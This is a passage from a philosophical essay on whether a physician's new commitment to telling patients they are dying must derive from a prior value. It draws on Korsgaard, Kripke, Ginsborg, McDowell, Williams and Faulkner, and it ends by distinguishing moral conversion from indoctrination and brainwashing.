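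Small differences in the doctor's life could also change which specification fits best. According to another dissertation, *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), a small change in circumstances can radically change what counts as most coherent. If the doctor's mother had been ill that year and had begged not to hear the diagnosis, sparing might have fitted better.

Experience might settle the matter where fit does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses John Stuart Mill's idea of "experiments in living", in which people try something to see whether it works, while staying open about what "working" means. The doctor might start telling some of her patients. She sees one of them make peace with his brother and another refuse a last operation, and she finds that she is glad to have made this possible. She has then learned something about what care consists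 in, rather than that informing patients causes some result she already wanted. This would also help explain why doctors in both surveys credited clinical experience for opposite policies. If their shared end did not settle what counted as success, the same experience could seem to support either policy.

In his later work Richardson describes specification as creating something new. Cruft (2023) explains in *Moral powers and the moral community* that, for Richardson, two people can work out together how to respect a right that one of them holds but that is still indeterminate. If others accept their solution and the moral community eventually ratifies it, this creates a new moral norm. The doctor and her patient could be such a pair. Richardson is writing about norms that bind everyone, not about what one person values, so he has not conceded that the doctor's value was new. But if making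 a right definite can create a norm, it is hard to see why making her end definite could only uncover a value she already held. Benjamin Bagley bases an account of blame on a similar indeterminacy in what wrongdoers value.

### Korsgaard on what every agent values

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues, following Kant, that anyone who acts at all must value something in particular. *The Sources of Normativity* (Korsgaard 1992) begins with the fact that human beings notice their own impulses and can ask whether to act on them. The doctor, for example, feels an urge to reassure her patient and can ask whether it gives her a reason to do so.

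To answer, she needs some idea of who she is. Korsgaard calls this a *practical identity*. *«Practical Identity» and Morality According to Korsgaard* quotes her definition, "the description under which you value yourself" and find your life worth living and your actions worth undertaking. Being a doctor, a daughter or a citizen can be a practical identity. Practical identities bring obligations, because there are things a person could not do and still think of herself that way.

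The doctor could give up any one of these identities but not all of them, because she would then have no reasons and could not act. She needs some identity because she is a creature who reflects on her impulses, and she would need one even if she had never studied medicine. Korsgaard concludes that whenever the doctor treats one of her identities as a source of reasons, she also values being a creature of this kind, which Korsgaard calls valuing one's own humanity.

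Korsgaard extends the argument to other people by claiming that reasons, like the meanings of words, are public. If a stranger whom you are hurting asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you can't treat his words as noise. You see that you would object in his place, and that your objection would give the person hurting you a reason to stop. By the same reasoning, his objection gives you a reason to stop. On this argument, anyone who values her own humanity must value other people's too.

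According to Garnett's critical notice (2011), Korsgaard's argument in *Self-Constitution* (2009) starts from the idea that to act is to make oneself the cause of some end. To be a cause at all, the doctor must use means that work. For *her* to be the cause, what she does must come from her own activity and not merely from forces at work in her.

Korsgaard uses this second requirement to argue that agents must act on general principles. Suppose the doctor hides the diagnosis because her patient is frightened, but does not regard his fear as a reason that would apply in any similar case. Then, Korsgaard argues, nothing distinguishes the doctor from the impulse she has at that moment. To be the one who acts, she must treat his fear as a reason in all similar cases, though she can revise this later. By choosing in this way, she makes herself into a unified agent, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution.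 Callard denies that a person can create a new self by endorsing what she finds in herself.

Korsgaard compares these requirements to the standards for building a house. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house, whatever its builder was hoping for. In the same way, an agent who violates the principles of action is defective *as* an agent. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, summarise the idea as the claim that we commit ourselves to these principles by willing anything at all. They refer readers to David Enoch, who asks why anyone should care about being an agent rather than something very similar that these principles do not bind. A defender can answer that nobody can ask this question without already deliberating as an agent. Enoch replies that even if we can't escape being agents, it doesn't follow that we have reason to be good ones.

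Others doubt that agency has a definite enough nature for the argument to work. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, compares agency with art because people can keep arguing about what each essentially is. He thinks this undermines traditional attempts to derive standards from agency, though he proposes another way to pursue the project. Garnett questions two of the main steps in Korsgaard's argument.

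### From valuing humanity to telling the patient

If Korsgaard is right, the doctors in Oken's survey and those in Novack and colleagues' survey all valued humanity. That shared value can't by itself explain why the two groups preferred opposite policies.

Asking the doctor to act on a general principle doesn't obviously help either. She might sincerely accept that all doctors should spare all frightened patients, and hope that her colleagues will spare her when she is a frightened patient herself.

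A Korsgaardian can answer that nobody acts on the value of humanity alone. The doctor acts as a doctor, and valuing humanity limits what being a good doctor can mean. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* describes the identity we all value as that of a potential citizen in a kingdom of ends, Kant's phrase for a community whose members live under laws they make together. A citizen of such a community would not treat another in a way that he has no chance to accept or refuse. A man who thinks he has an ulcer has no chance to accept or refuse being lied to about his cancer. The doctor's own willingness to be lied to makes no difference, because the patient has not agreed to be lied to. He also depends on her to find out what is wrong with him, so the argument supports something close to his complaint that she made decisions that belonged to him.

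This answer can settle a question that Richardson's test of fit left open, because sparing could fit with everything else the doctor wanted and still fail the Kantian test. Richardson already sketched a Kantian version of his own theory in his dissertation, with objective ends that agents are obliged to adopt. A defender of an indefinite starting point probably does best to combine the two accounts. The doctor's ends and her profession would then make the starting point more definite, and respect for humanity would rule out some ways of doing so.

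It is less clear that the doctor *already held* the value this reasoning starts from. If Korsgaard is right, the doctor was committed all along to giving weight to her patients' say, but only in the way that someone who accepts the axioms of geometry is committed to theorems he has never thought about. He doesn't yet believe those theorems, and likewise the doctor did not value her patients' say before the confrontation.

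A Korsgaardian could point to smaller signs of respect, such as the doctor asking patients' permission before examining them. If those signs show that she cared whether patients had a say, they are evidence of an ordinary earlier value, and the defender doesn't need an argument about agency to find it. If she was only following hospital etiquette, Korsgaard's argument may still give her a reason to accept the patient's complaint. But she could find no mistake in that argument and still feel no worse about the ulcer story.

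## The view that a sense of what is fitting can come before any rule

Some weeks after the confrontation, the doctor has another patient with cancer. She is about to tell his wife before she tells him, as she always does, but she stops at the door because it seems wrong. She couldn't name a rule she was about to break. She hasn't worked out what caring for patients consists in, and she hasn't considered any argument about humanity.

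A defender of the prior-value claim will say she must be applying a value she hasn't put into words. But perhaps she simply saw that going to the wife first did not fit, and any rule she states later will come from judgments like this one. Philosophical work on how anyone manages to apply a rule at all helps to decide between these descriptions.

### Why rules can't always rest on further rules

To follow the rule "Spare frightened patients distressing news", the doctor has to recognise that her patient is frightened. If she needed another rule for this, such as "Count a patient as frightened if his hands shake", she would need a third to distinguish shaking caused by fear from shaking caused by cold, and so on. If applying a rule always took a further rule, nobody could begin to apply one. Ludwig Wittgenstein made this regress famous in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). The usual conclusion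 is that people must at some point apply a rule without consulting another.

The regress alone does little to weaken the prior-value claim, because someone who applies a rule without a further rule still has a rule. The American philosopher Robert Brandom stops the regress with norms that are implicit in practice. As Del Mar explains in *Normativity and Thoughtfulness* (2009), Brandom thinks people can treat a performance as correct through what they do, without having stated any rule. A defender of the prior-value claim could likewise say that respect for patients' decisions was implicit in the doctor's conduct long before she could express it. This would be true only if her conduct contained that norm rather than another that fits it equally well.

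### What did you mean by "plus"?

The American philosopher Saul Kripke showed how hard it is to establish which rule someone has been following in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, you answer "125". A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*. The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and otherwise it is 5. If so, you should have answered "5" to keep using the word as you had before. Your earlier answers all fit both functions, so the sceptic asks what fact about you made it true that you meant plus.

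You might reply that you learned to add by counting out one number and then counting on by the other. But as Thornton (2021) explains in *Bootstrapping conceptual normativity?*, you may have used "count" for something that matches counting only as far as 57. The sceptic can raise the same doubt about any further rule you cite.

You might say instead that you were disposed to answer "125". Kripke objects that your dispositions seem to be finite, while addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers. He adds that people are disposed to make mistakes. His main objection is that being disposed to give an answer doesn't make it the answer you *ought* to give. The last possible reply is that meaning plus is a basic state that nothing else explains, but Kripke finds this reply desperate and such a state mysterious. He concludes that there is no fact about what you meant, or about which rule anyone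 has ever followed.

In Kripke's example, the sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 but doubts what you meant by "plus". Kripke argues mainly by elimination, so his conclusion is only as strong as his objections to each candidate for what fixes that meaning.

The doctor's record can likewise be read in two ways. Everything she had done for the sick before she met her first incurable patient might have fitted both "Do what comforts them" and "Do what comforts them, unless that takes a decision out of their hands". Her past conduct alone therefore can't show which norm was implicit in it, and this also makes it less clear what it means to call a new standard an "instance" of an old value. But the sceptic's argument is a problem for anyone who talks about rules or values, not just for the prior-value claim. If it is sound, there is also no fact about whether she ever cared about comfort.

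### Ginsborg's answer

Ginsborg (2011) notes in *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* that the sceptic challenges you both to find a fact that made it true that you meant plus and to say why you are so confident that you should now answer "125". Kripke assumes that your confidence about the answer rests only on your confidence about what you meant, so you can't meet the second challenge until you have met the first. Ginsborg denies this, because she thinks that, given your earlier answers, you ought to say "125" whatever you meant by them, even if you meant nothing.

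She explains this "ought" with the example of a child who has learned to count by twos. The child says "38, 40, 42", and an adult asks whether she should have said "43" instead. If the child had learned by doing sums, she could answer that 40 and 2 make 42. But she may have learned the way children learn ordinary counting, by listening to other people and following their example. In that case, she may not understand the question "What is 40 plus 2?", or know what saying "42" after "40" has in common with saying "40" after "38". She could still be surprised by the adult's suggestion and insist that 42 comes next, or belongs there.

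Ginsborg takes the child's protest at face value. The child thinks "42" is the appropriate thing to say after what she has already said, and her thinking so doesn't depend on having recognised a rule that it follows. Ginsborg calls this *primitive normativity*, meaning roughly "normativity which does not depend on conformity to an antecedently recognized rule". A response that someone takes to be fitting in this way has primitive appropriateness for her. In another example, a child who has not yet mastered the word "green" copies an adult putting green things in a box. She thinks the green spoon belongs in the box and the blue one doesn't. She can't be following the rule "Put the green things in the box", because she would need the concept green to understand it.

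A trained parrot can also say "green" when it sees something green. Its trainer may have used only samples that were green, opaque and inedible, but a typical parrot will go on to say "green" to a translucent green cup or a green apple. The training alone doesn't account for this. The parrot has an innate tendency to generalise from samples in one way and not another, and Ginsborg thinks that children do too. This tendency, together with the training, fully explains why the child says "42". Unlike the parrot, the child also takes what she says to be appropriate. On this account, "42" strikes her as fitting because she is naturally inclined to go on that way, not the other way round.

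### How the child gets from there to a rule

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a basic concept. As Thornton sets out the argument, learning a concept is a rational process, unlike getting it from a pill or a blow to the head, and the only plausible process of this kind is forming a hypothesis and testing it. But a child who wonders whether "green" applies to green things must already have the concept green, so she can't learn it this way.

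The prior-value claim is similarly appealing. It holds that the doctor could recognise her silence as a wrong to the patient only if she already had the value that makes it wrong.

Ginsborg's account allows the child to learn a rule through practice. As she sorts the spoons, she comes to see the green ones as belonging together, and this is a way of catching on to what they have in common. If she instead needed the rule before she could count by twos, practice would only make her better at using a rule she already had, and we would still have to explain how she got it. If she only acquired a habit, as a parrot might, it is hard to see how the habit would bring her closer to a rule.

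Ginsborg goes further and says that, at least in cases like these, grasping the add-two rule consists in being reliably disposed to count by twos and taking each number one says to be primitively appropriate. This also answers the sceptic's demand for a fact that makes it true that you meant plus. The fact is that you were disposed to give sums and to take each sum as the fitting answer. If you forget to carry and say "115", you have failed to do what you were disposed to regard as appropriate, so we can call your answer a mistake. A lump of salt that doesn't dissolve hasn't done what it was disposed to do, but it has made no mistake, because it doesn't regard anything as appropriate.

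In a note, Ginsborg says she is inclined to reject the idea that a child who finds a number fitting must already have the rule, because a child can find some of her responses fitting before she is reliable enough to count as grasping it. The doctor at the door may be at this stage. She sees that one act doesn't fit, but she couldn't yet be relied on to see the same in other cases.

The examples are imagined, and Ginsborg admits she can't definitively rule out other interpretations. The child may feel only pleasure at the thought of an adult's approval, or she may have a rule she can't express. Developmental psychologists have studied how readily children infer norms from single acts, but Ginsborg relies mainly on philosophical argument, above all her answer to Kripke.

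### Whether the child must have a concept already

To take "42" as appropriate, the child presumably has to think that it is appropriate, which requires the concept of appropriateness. Ginsborg accepts this, but replies that people don't seem to acquire this concept by going on from examples of a word, as they do with "green" and "plus", so the sceptic can't raise the same doubt about it. For this reason she describes her account as only partly reductive, since it explains rules by something more basic that is still normative.

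This concession does little to support the claim that a new standard must come from a prior value. The doctor could find acts fitting or unfitting without already holding a value that covered the ulcer story, just as someone can have a sense of humour without already knowing a particular joke. Williams might include this ability in the doctor's motivational set, but she didn't care about it for its own sake.

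Verheggen doubts that Ginsborg has explained how the child differs from the parrot. To say that only the child is aware of appropriateness comes close to saying that only the child understands because only she has the ability to understand. Ginsborg's best answer is that this awareness leads the child to protest when the adult suggests "43", and makes it meaningful to say that she could make a mistake. Ginsborg doesn't explain where the awareness comes from, but she says openly that she takes it as basic. *Animal Normativity* (2019) uses Ginsborg's idea to describe what normativity in non-human animals could consist in, so the contrast doesn't have to be between humans and other animals.

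Verheggen also asks how a person gets from finding a response appropriate to understanding that some responses are correct and others incorrect. This question is harder to answer, and it matters more for the doctor, who ends up condemning what she did.

Other critics think the account suits only simple cases, in which people can't state the rule they follow. Ginsborg agrees that it has limits, and intends it for words that people can learn as children learn their first language. If you instead stipulate that a new sign means quus, you will answer "5" because of the stipulation, even if "5" doesn't strike you as fitting your earlier answers.

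The doctor can now explain that the decision belonged to her patient, which makes her look like a sophisticated case, but she could not explain this at the door. Ginsborg thinks that an adult who knows the add-two rule can still find that "42" fits the preceding numbers without relying on the rule. So a person can have a reason she can state and also a sense of fit that doesn't depend on it. The doctor's giving a reason now doesn't show that the reason came first.

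### Thornton's local conception

Thornton thinks Ginsborg has gone too far in removing the rule from the child's mind. If the child has no conception of what she is trying to do, she can't fail to do it, and it is hard to see how her counting differs from behaviour that merely happens to accord with a rule. He also thinks the sceptic's problem could return, since the numbers she has said so far fit endless ways of continuing the series.

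Thornton prefers to credit the child with a *local conception* of the rule. She can show you what goes in the box and what doesn't, but she can express the rule only by pointing and giving examples. Her conception may also cover fewer cases than ours. She might be sure about brightly coloured toys but not know what to do with very dark greens or clear green glass. Learning the word "green" would then involve comparing her rougher grouping with other people's use of the word, and extending or refining the grouping. This avoids Fodor's circle, because her first conception isn't yet the concept she learns.

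Ginsborg could reply that the child in her example does have some idea of what she is doing. The child thinks that 42 belongs after 40, and lacks only an idea of what this step has in common with the earlier ones. Thornton's alternative also has limits. He concedes that a rule shown in examples is as open to Kripke's doubts as one stated in words, so he needs a separate answer to the sceptic. He also concedes that a local conception is already conceptual, so it can't explain how anyone first acquires concepts.

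The doctor had plenty of concepts, so Thornton's second concession matters less in her case. On his view, she might already have had a local conception of not deciding for other people, which she could have shown by pointing to her father's interference and little else. His view is closer than Ginsborg's to the claim that a new standard must come from a value one already held. But if the doctor's earlier conception did not apply on the ward, it did not cover the ulcer story, and she had to extend it before she could use it to condemn the story.

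### From counting to conduct

A child who says "43" wrongs nobody, so to apply these ideas to the doctor, we need some reason to think that people also judge conduct without consulting rules. Erik Rietveld's *Situated normativity* (2008) begins with people in a lift, who stand a suitable distance apart without thinking about it. Rietveld uses the term *situated normativity* for the ability to tell better from worse, or adequate from inadequate, in a particular situation. His main examples are skilled workers whom Wittgenstein described. A tailor sees that a lapel is too wide and cuts it narrower. Rietveld calls the tailor's reaction *directed discontent*, because the tailor feels uneasy about a particular thing and this unease moves him to put it right. *Inviting complementary perspectives on situated normativity in everyday life* (2010) extends the idea from experts to ordinary competent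 behaviour.

The doctor's hesitation at the door looks like directed discontent, because it is about one act and moves her to turn round and see the patient first. A critic can also produce such discontent without giving a rule. An architecture teacher may say only that a staircase looks awkward, and the student learns to see what is wrong with it.

But according to *Situated normativity*, a person who follows a rule without reflection can get things right because she reliably takes part in a communal custom. The custom on the doctor's ward was not to tell patients they were dying, so a doctor with a good feel for it would have winced when a colleague did. Rietveld's account therefore explains the doctor's earlier comfort with the ulcer story better than her later unease. It also fits the trainee of the 1970s, who absorbed from her seniors the habit of telling patients.

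Del Mar (2009), in *Social Normativity*, gives more attention to how customs change. He denies that people have to derive what is appropriate from requirements that already exist. In his example, a lecturer disapproves of a student chatting. The lecturer may think that chatting gets in the way of learning, but he may simply have come to expect silence without asking what it is for. If he did ask, he might decide that a little chatter relaxes students and helps them learn.

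According to Del Mar, people don't notice what they take for granted until something unexpected happens. If they don't want it to become a practice, they start to treat what they had taken for granted as a norm. *Social normativity for legal philosophers* therefore puts learning and unlearning what to anticipate at the centre of social normativity.

Del Mar rejects Brandom's implicit norms because he thinks norms develop only in hindsight. This is a reason for caution about the doctor, because once she can say the decision belonged to her patient, it is easy to find the same idea in her earlier conduct and conclude that it was there all along.

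Brandom could answer that surprise is not disapproval. Thunder from a clear sky surprises people without seeming inappropriate. In Del Mar's description, people also don't *want* the surprising thing repeated, and a defender of the prior-value claim will say that this reluctance comes from an earlier value. That may be right, but the lecturer may be reluctant only because he is used to silence, which isn't the same as valuing it.

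Del Mar (2012), in *The Normative Dimension of Social Life from a Second-Person Perspective*, retells a folktale about a young man called Khushim. His mother teaches him greetings, and he shouts them all at a funeral procession. She teaches him what to say to mourners, and he says it at a wedding. She teaches him to congratulate people, and he sings and dances in front of a burning house. His repeated mistakes suggest that more rules, even rules about when to use the others, would not be enough. Del Mar thinks Khushim lacks patience, hesitation and a willingness to learn from the people in front of him. With these abilities, he could use his mother's rules as resources without assuming that they determine what is appropriate.

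The doctor used to tell the ulcer story to anyone who fitted the description, much as Khushim used his greetings. In *Normativity and Thoughtfulness*, Del Mar describes what he calls *concern*, the ability to notice that someone or something needs care. He adds that nobody can list in advance what will need it. A defender may reply that concern is itself a value the doctor had from the start, but if nobody can say in advance what it covers, it helps the defender no more than the indefinite aim of caring for patients did.

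### What the doctor needs besides a sense of misfit

At the door, the doctor finds that one act doesn't fit, but by the end she is committed to a standard and thinks she wronged a man by breaking it. On Ginsborg's account, a child who finds "42" appropriate doesn't have to think that a child who says "43" has made a mistake, since the other child might be saying numbers at random. To call it a mistake, the first child needs a further assumption, for instance that the other is following the add-two rule or is also disposed to regard "42" as appropriate. The doctor can't assume anything like this about her earlier self, who was disposed to regard the ulcer story as appropriate, so by this test the story was not a mistake.

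In another, more helpful case of Ginsborg's, someone means quus by "plus" without realising it. He says "5", which is correct by what he means and seems fitting to him. Ginsborg still holds that, given his earlier answers, he ought in the primitive sense to have said "125". So a response can seem fitting to the person who gives it without being fitting. The doctor could say this about the ulcer story.

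The doctor would then have to explain why we should trust her present sense of what fits over her earlier one. Ginsborg faces a similar question about a child who finds "43" just as natural as other children find "42". She answers that the mere possibility of conflicting intuitions doesn't undermine our own, and cites Williams, who thought that people can stay committed to their basic ethical principles even if they can't refute every rival from neutral premises. But the doctor faces an actual conflict, since most of the physicians in Oken's survey took the opposite view, and until recently so did she. She may be entitled to her new judgment, but she can't defend it as something any normal person would see.

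The doctor also has to decide which feelings to trust, since telling a man that he is dying still feels cruel to her, and that is also a sense of misfit. She might follow both feelings through several cases. Suppose her dread of telling patients fades as she sees them bear the news, while her discomfort at going to the wife first spreads to other acts, such as arranging an operation before mentioning it to the patient. She would then be responding in a reliable pattern and finding each response fitting, which is what grasping a rule amounts to for Ginsborg. Around then, she might be able to state the rule.

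Even so, she might not be committed to it. A tailor who narrows a lapel needn't feel that he has failed anyone, and a person who steps back in a lift is not admitting a fault. The doctor has a commitment only if she regards going to the wife first as her own failing. She would then feel that she owed the first patient an apology, and if she was tired one day and told a comforting lie, she would not excuse it on the grounds that it had felt natural.

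A defender can say, probably correctly, that she took her unease so seriously only because she already cared about her patients. But the same care also made her feel that telling them was cruel, so it doesn't explain why one feeling outweighed the other.

It is also unclear why the doctor felt uneasy at all. Training and natural inclination give the child her sense of what comes next. The doctor's training favoured going to the wife first, and she had done so for years without unease. Yet a few weeks after one patient complained, it looked wrong to her before she could say why.

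## Conversion, and how it differs from brainwashing

John McDowell's work on moral perception suggests that the doctor may have been uneasy because she had learned to see something that had been on the ward all along. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what kindness requires, and calls this sensitivity "a sort of perceptual capacity". A kind person can have it without having the concept of kindness. On this description, the doctor stopped at the door because she saw that her patient had a claim to hear the news first, even though she could not yet put it into words. Ginsborg treats the sense of fit as basic, but for McDowell a reliable sensitivity gives a person knowledge.

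If the doctor now knows that her patient has this claim, her earlier patients presumably had it too. Their claim gave her a reason to tell them even when nothing in her outlook led to it. Williams denies that such reasons exist.

### The step that McDowell rejects

In *Might there be external reasons?*, a chapter first published in 1995, McDowell (2012) praises Williams's flexible conception of what a person can deliberate from. He also accepts Williams's demand that anyone who comes to believe in an external reason must do so because she is considering the matter correctly. Williams infers from this demand that correct deliberation would have to bring about the change, which is impossible if nothing in her old motives leads to it.

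McDowell rejects the inference. A person who considers a matter correctly may have come to do so by some means other than considering things correctly, just as someone who can read music didn't learn to do so by reading music. McDowell describes the change in a person's motives as "a transition to deliberating correctly, not one effected by deliberating correctly".

Upbringing usually brings this about. McDowell follows Aristotle in thinking that children who grow up in a decent moral community acquire habits of feeling and thought that let them see reasons they would otherwise miss. He calls these habits *second nature*. *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons* (Cadilha, 2019) illustrates the view with a passer-by who drops a wallet. A well-brought-up person sees a reason to give it back. A badly brought-up person has the same reason but can't see it, and an adult in this position might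 need something like a conversion. By this McDowell means "an intelligible shift in motivational orientation" that reasoning from existing motives does not produce. Once she has changed, the reason can explain why she returns the wallet, as Williams requires.

Williams replied that on this account, "She has a reason to return the wallet" is a statement about what a well-brought-up person would do in her circumstances, and no longer about her. Similarly, telling the doctor in 1960 that she had a reason to inform her patient would only mean that a good doctor would have informed him. McDowell's defenders might accept this. The patient was complaining about what the doctor owed him, and he would hardly have withdrawn the complaint on learning that nothing in her outlook supported it.

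### Reasons a person can't recognise

Philip Pettit and Michael Smith respond to McDowell in *External Reasons* (2008). In a passage Cadilha quotes, they say that on his view agents have reasons "that they don't have the capacity to recognize and respond to", and could develop the capacity only by converting. This makes it hard to see what it means to *have* such a reason. When we tell a colleague that she has a reason to check a dosage, we assume she can see why it matters if she thinks about it. If no amount of careful thought would have shown the doctor why her silence mattered, she seems to have been unlucky rather than to have ignored a reason.

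Smith's own account of reasoning offers a way to avoid this. If a doctor could have reached her new concern by making sense of her scattered resentments, she had the capacity all along and needed no conversion. But if she had never minded anyone's interference, she had nothing to reason from, so either she had no reason to tell her patient or she had one she could not have reached.

McDowell can reply that people often need training before they can recognise what is in front of them. A first-year medical student can't see the tumour on an X-ray, but it is there and is a reason to operate. She will learn to see it with enough practice, though nobody could argue her into it.

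The comparison also shows that the moral case lacks an outside check. A surgeon can open the patient up and show the student the tumour, using a method she already trusts. Cadilha objects that McDowell has nothing comparable to offer. McDowell thinks people can criticise their own moral outlook, but only from within it, and he dismisses the search for an outside check as a "fantasy". The doctor's teachers had also initiated her into a tradition. They would have said that she was properly trained, and that a colleague who told patients they were dying lacked the sensitivity a doctor needs.

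Cadilha adds that on McDowell's view only people lucky enough to have had a decent upbringing can see moral reasons. She quotes the German philosopher Axel Honneth, who says that argument won't give other people a moral sensibility, just as it won't make someone closed to modern music enjoy twelve-tone pieces. Their bad luck may be a good reason not to blame them, but it doesn't show that the lucky ones see wrongly, since people also need luck to get a good physics teacher. The lack of an outside check is a more serious problem, because a person whose training had distorted her vision would feel just as sure of what she saw.

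### What changes in a conversion

McDowell says little about what happens to a person who converts. Faulkner (2019) gives a fuller account in *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*. On this account, conversion changes a person's whole way of thinking, including how she sees things, what she values and how she deliberates. A change in a single belief is not a conversion unless much else changes with it.

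The new way of thinking must also be *prospectively unintelligible*. It must lead to some judgment that the person can neither see to be true nor reach by reasoning while she still thinks in the old way, though she may understand the words. Before his vision on the road to Damascus, Saul knew what the followers of Jesus claimed, but he couldn't see how anyone could believe it.

Faulkner also requires that the person could not choose the change, that her old way of thinking has become unintelligible to her in turn, or both. He calls a change a *conversion* if it has all three features, as Saul's did, and a *revolution* if it has only two. The move from Ptolemy's astronomy to that of Copernicus was a revolution because nobody chose it, but Copernicans could still explain why the old theory had worked as well as it did. Having a first child can change what people care about in ways they couldn't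 have foreseen, the American philosopher L. A. Paul argues, but it can be a revolution rather than a conversion because people do choose it.

Faulkner uses an example from the philosopher Michael Lynch to show that argument can't always lead a person from one way of thinking to another. Abel, a new fundamentalist, believes that the earth is 7,000 years old because the Bible says so. Cain relies on fossils and historical records. Both want the truth about the earth's age, but they accept different methods of finding it and share no further principle that would settle which is better. Each can defend his method only by an argument that already assumes it, so Cain can't reason his way to Abel's belief. Faulkner here draws a sharp line between rational thought and conversion, whereas Williams saw none.

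The doctor's change fits Faulkner's definition of a revolution better than his definition of a conversion. She didn't choose it, and when the patient first complained, she couldn't see his point or reason her way to it. But her old outlook still makes sense to her. She knows why she told the ulcer story, and telling patients still feels cruel. Faulkner adds that what one person finds unintelligible at one time may be intelligible to someone else, or to the same person a month later.

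### Whether a conversion can be justified

This classification matters because Faulkner thinks revolutions are easier to justify. If a person can make sense of her old outlook from within her new one, the two must share some principles. There is then a route from the old outlook to the new, even if she could not have found it. What happened to her made her aware of reasons that were already available, as a diagram does in a mathematical proof.

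Anyone who defends the doctor this way grants Williams much of his case. If she could reach her new standard from what she already accepted, Williams can say that her reason was internal from the start and that the patient only helped her find it. The better we can justify her change this way, the less it looks like the discovery of an external reason.

Changes that people choose can have a practical justification. Paul thinks someone may rationally choose an experience that will change her preferences if she wants to find out how they will change. The philosopher John Campbell suggests a less self-absorbed motive. His example is someone who takes a teaching job at a high school in a bad part of town. She may expect the job to change her, but she takes it to help the children.

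A full conversion can't be justified either beforehand or afterwards. Beforehand, the person can't foresee her new outlook or reason her way to it. Afterwards, she shares no standard with her former self by which to show that she has improved. And because she couldn't choose the change, she can't defend it as a good choice. According to Faulkner, a sudden revelation like Saul's has a cause, but that cause doesn't rationally explain the new outlook any more than a blow to the head would.

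Faulkner sees slightly more room for reason in conversions that take time. His example is Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, whose life the philosopher Jonathan Lear describes in *Radical Hope*. For a Crow warrior, courage had meant planting a stick in the ground in battle and refusing to retreat from it. After the Crow moved to a reservation, nobody could be courageous in this way. Plenty Coups had dreamed about the chickadee, a bird that learns from others. Drawing on this dream, he came to think that courage now meant listening to learn what the Crow had to do to keep their lands.

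Lear thinks Plenty Coups was moved by a hope that his people would revive in a form he couldn't yet understand. Such a hope can't justify a conversion, because nobody can decide to convert, but Faulkner thinks it can justify doing things that might bring one about. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, similarly advised people who wanted to believe in God for the sake of eternal happiness to take holy water and have masses said, because belief could follow. Falling asleep works the same way, since a person can lie down and turn off the light but then has to wait.

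Faulkner says his discussion lends some support to Williams's charge that talk of external reasons is bluff. The discussion doesn't refute McDowell, who never claimed that a convert could justify herself to people who still think as she used to. McDowell thinks we can rely only on confidence in our own ethical outlook. But confidence is easy to produce, and indoctrinated people often have plenty of it.

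### A sincere recruit

Indoctrination instils beliefs or values in a way that makes a person hold them regardless of the reasons for or against them. Brainwashing is a more forcible form that wears down a person's resistance through isolation, exhaustion or fear. Anyone who thinks a person can acquire a value without deriving it from an earlier one needs to explain how the doctor's change differs from indoctrination and brainwashing.

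Suppose another doctor of her generation takes a job at a remote sanatorium whose founder teaches that cancer feeds on self-pity and that comforting patients kills them. The staff work long shifts, rarely meet outsiders and confess every evening to moments of softness. She objects at first, but after some months she believes she wronged the patients she used to comfort, and she is ashamed. She now judges her past conduct by a new standard, defends that standard in her own words and sees each lapse as a failing. By the definitions given earlier, she has a commitment, as the first doctor does.

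### Approval in hindsight

The first doctor is now glad that her patient confronted her. If the recruit leaves the sanatorium to nurse her sister, sleeps properly for a month and looks back on the place with horror, her horror is good evidence that the founder had taught her nothing. In that case, hindsight correctly distinguishes conversion from brainwashing.

If she stays, however, she will be as glad of her change as the first doctor is of hers. Paul's example of someone who chooses to become a vampire shows why. Before she is bitten, she finds the idea of drinking blood revolting. Afterwards, she finds it delicious, and her old tastes seem alien to her. She approves of the bite because of preferences it gave her, so she would approve whether or not it had done her any good. People are more certain to endorse a process afterwards the more thoroughly it changes their values.

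Asking the earlier self doesn't help either, because on the day of the confrontation the first doctor would have rejected the standard she now holds. Hindsight is more informative when it is unfavourable. A recruit who condemns her training does so despite everything the training did to make her approve of it, although her sister may have been trying to change her views too.

### Explaining the old view's error

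Copernican astronomers could explain why the sun seems to cross the sky and why their predecessors' theory had succeeded as far as it had. The first doctor can give a similar explanation. The ulcer story did spare her patient some bad weeks, and she had been paying attention to the fear she could see in him rather than to his plans. Abel has no comparable explanation of Cain's success with fossils, so the test gives the right result here.

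But almost any convert can tell *some* story about her former errors. Faulkner calls these conversion stories. The convert says that she used to be massively wrong, then describes what caused the error and what cured it. The apostle Paul could say that sin had blinded him when he was Saul. The recruit says that she comforted patients because she needed them to like her. Her story is easy to tell, and it is dangerous because she can use it to dismiss anyone who still disagrees with her.

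We could require the explanation to rely on something both outlooks accept, which is roughly what Faulkner requires before he will call an old way of thinking intelligible from the new one. "Sin blinded me" fails this test. Unfortunately, the recruit can pass it. She has always wanted her patients to live, and she says that the ones she comforted felt better for a week and died sooner. She is wrong, but her explanation has the right form. Plenty Coups may also fail the stricter test. A Crow warrior would once have been ashamed to pass up a chance to steal Sioux horses, and Faulkner thinks that nobody could revive this shame after reservation life had taken hold. Yet it would be odd to say that Plenty Coups's dream had indoctrinated him.

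### Sensitivity to counter-evidence

When a patient dies at the sanatorium, the founder says someone must secretly have pitied him. When a patient recovers, the founder takes the credit. The recruit accepts both explanations, so nothing that happens on the ward could change her mind. The first doctor, by contrast, would reconsider if several patients told her they wished they had never heard the diagnosis, and would probably start by asking people how much they wanted to know.

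Now suppose the founder sends dying patients away at night and lets his staff see only the ones who recover. The recruit keeps careful records and would give up his doctrine if the figures contradicted it. She responds to evidence as well as anybody could, but he controls which evidence she sees. She passes the test, although he has manipulated her just as much as before.

The test can also be unfair to firm moral convictions. Figures on how well patients fare could not refute the doctor's standard, because she took it from the first patient's complaint, which was about something else. She should still listen to arguments and think about hard cases. But a person who won't seriously consider an argument for torturing people for fun has not necessarily been indoctrinated.

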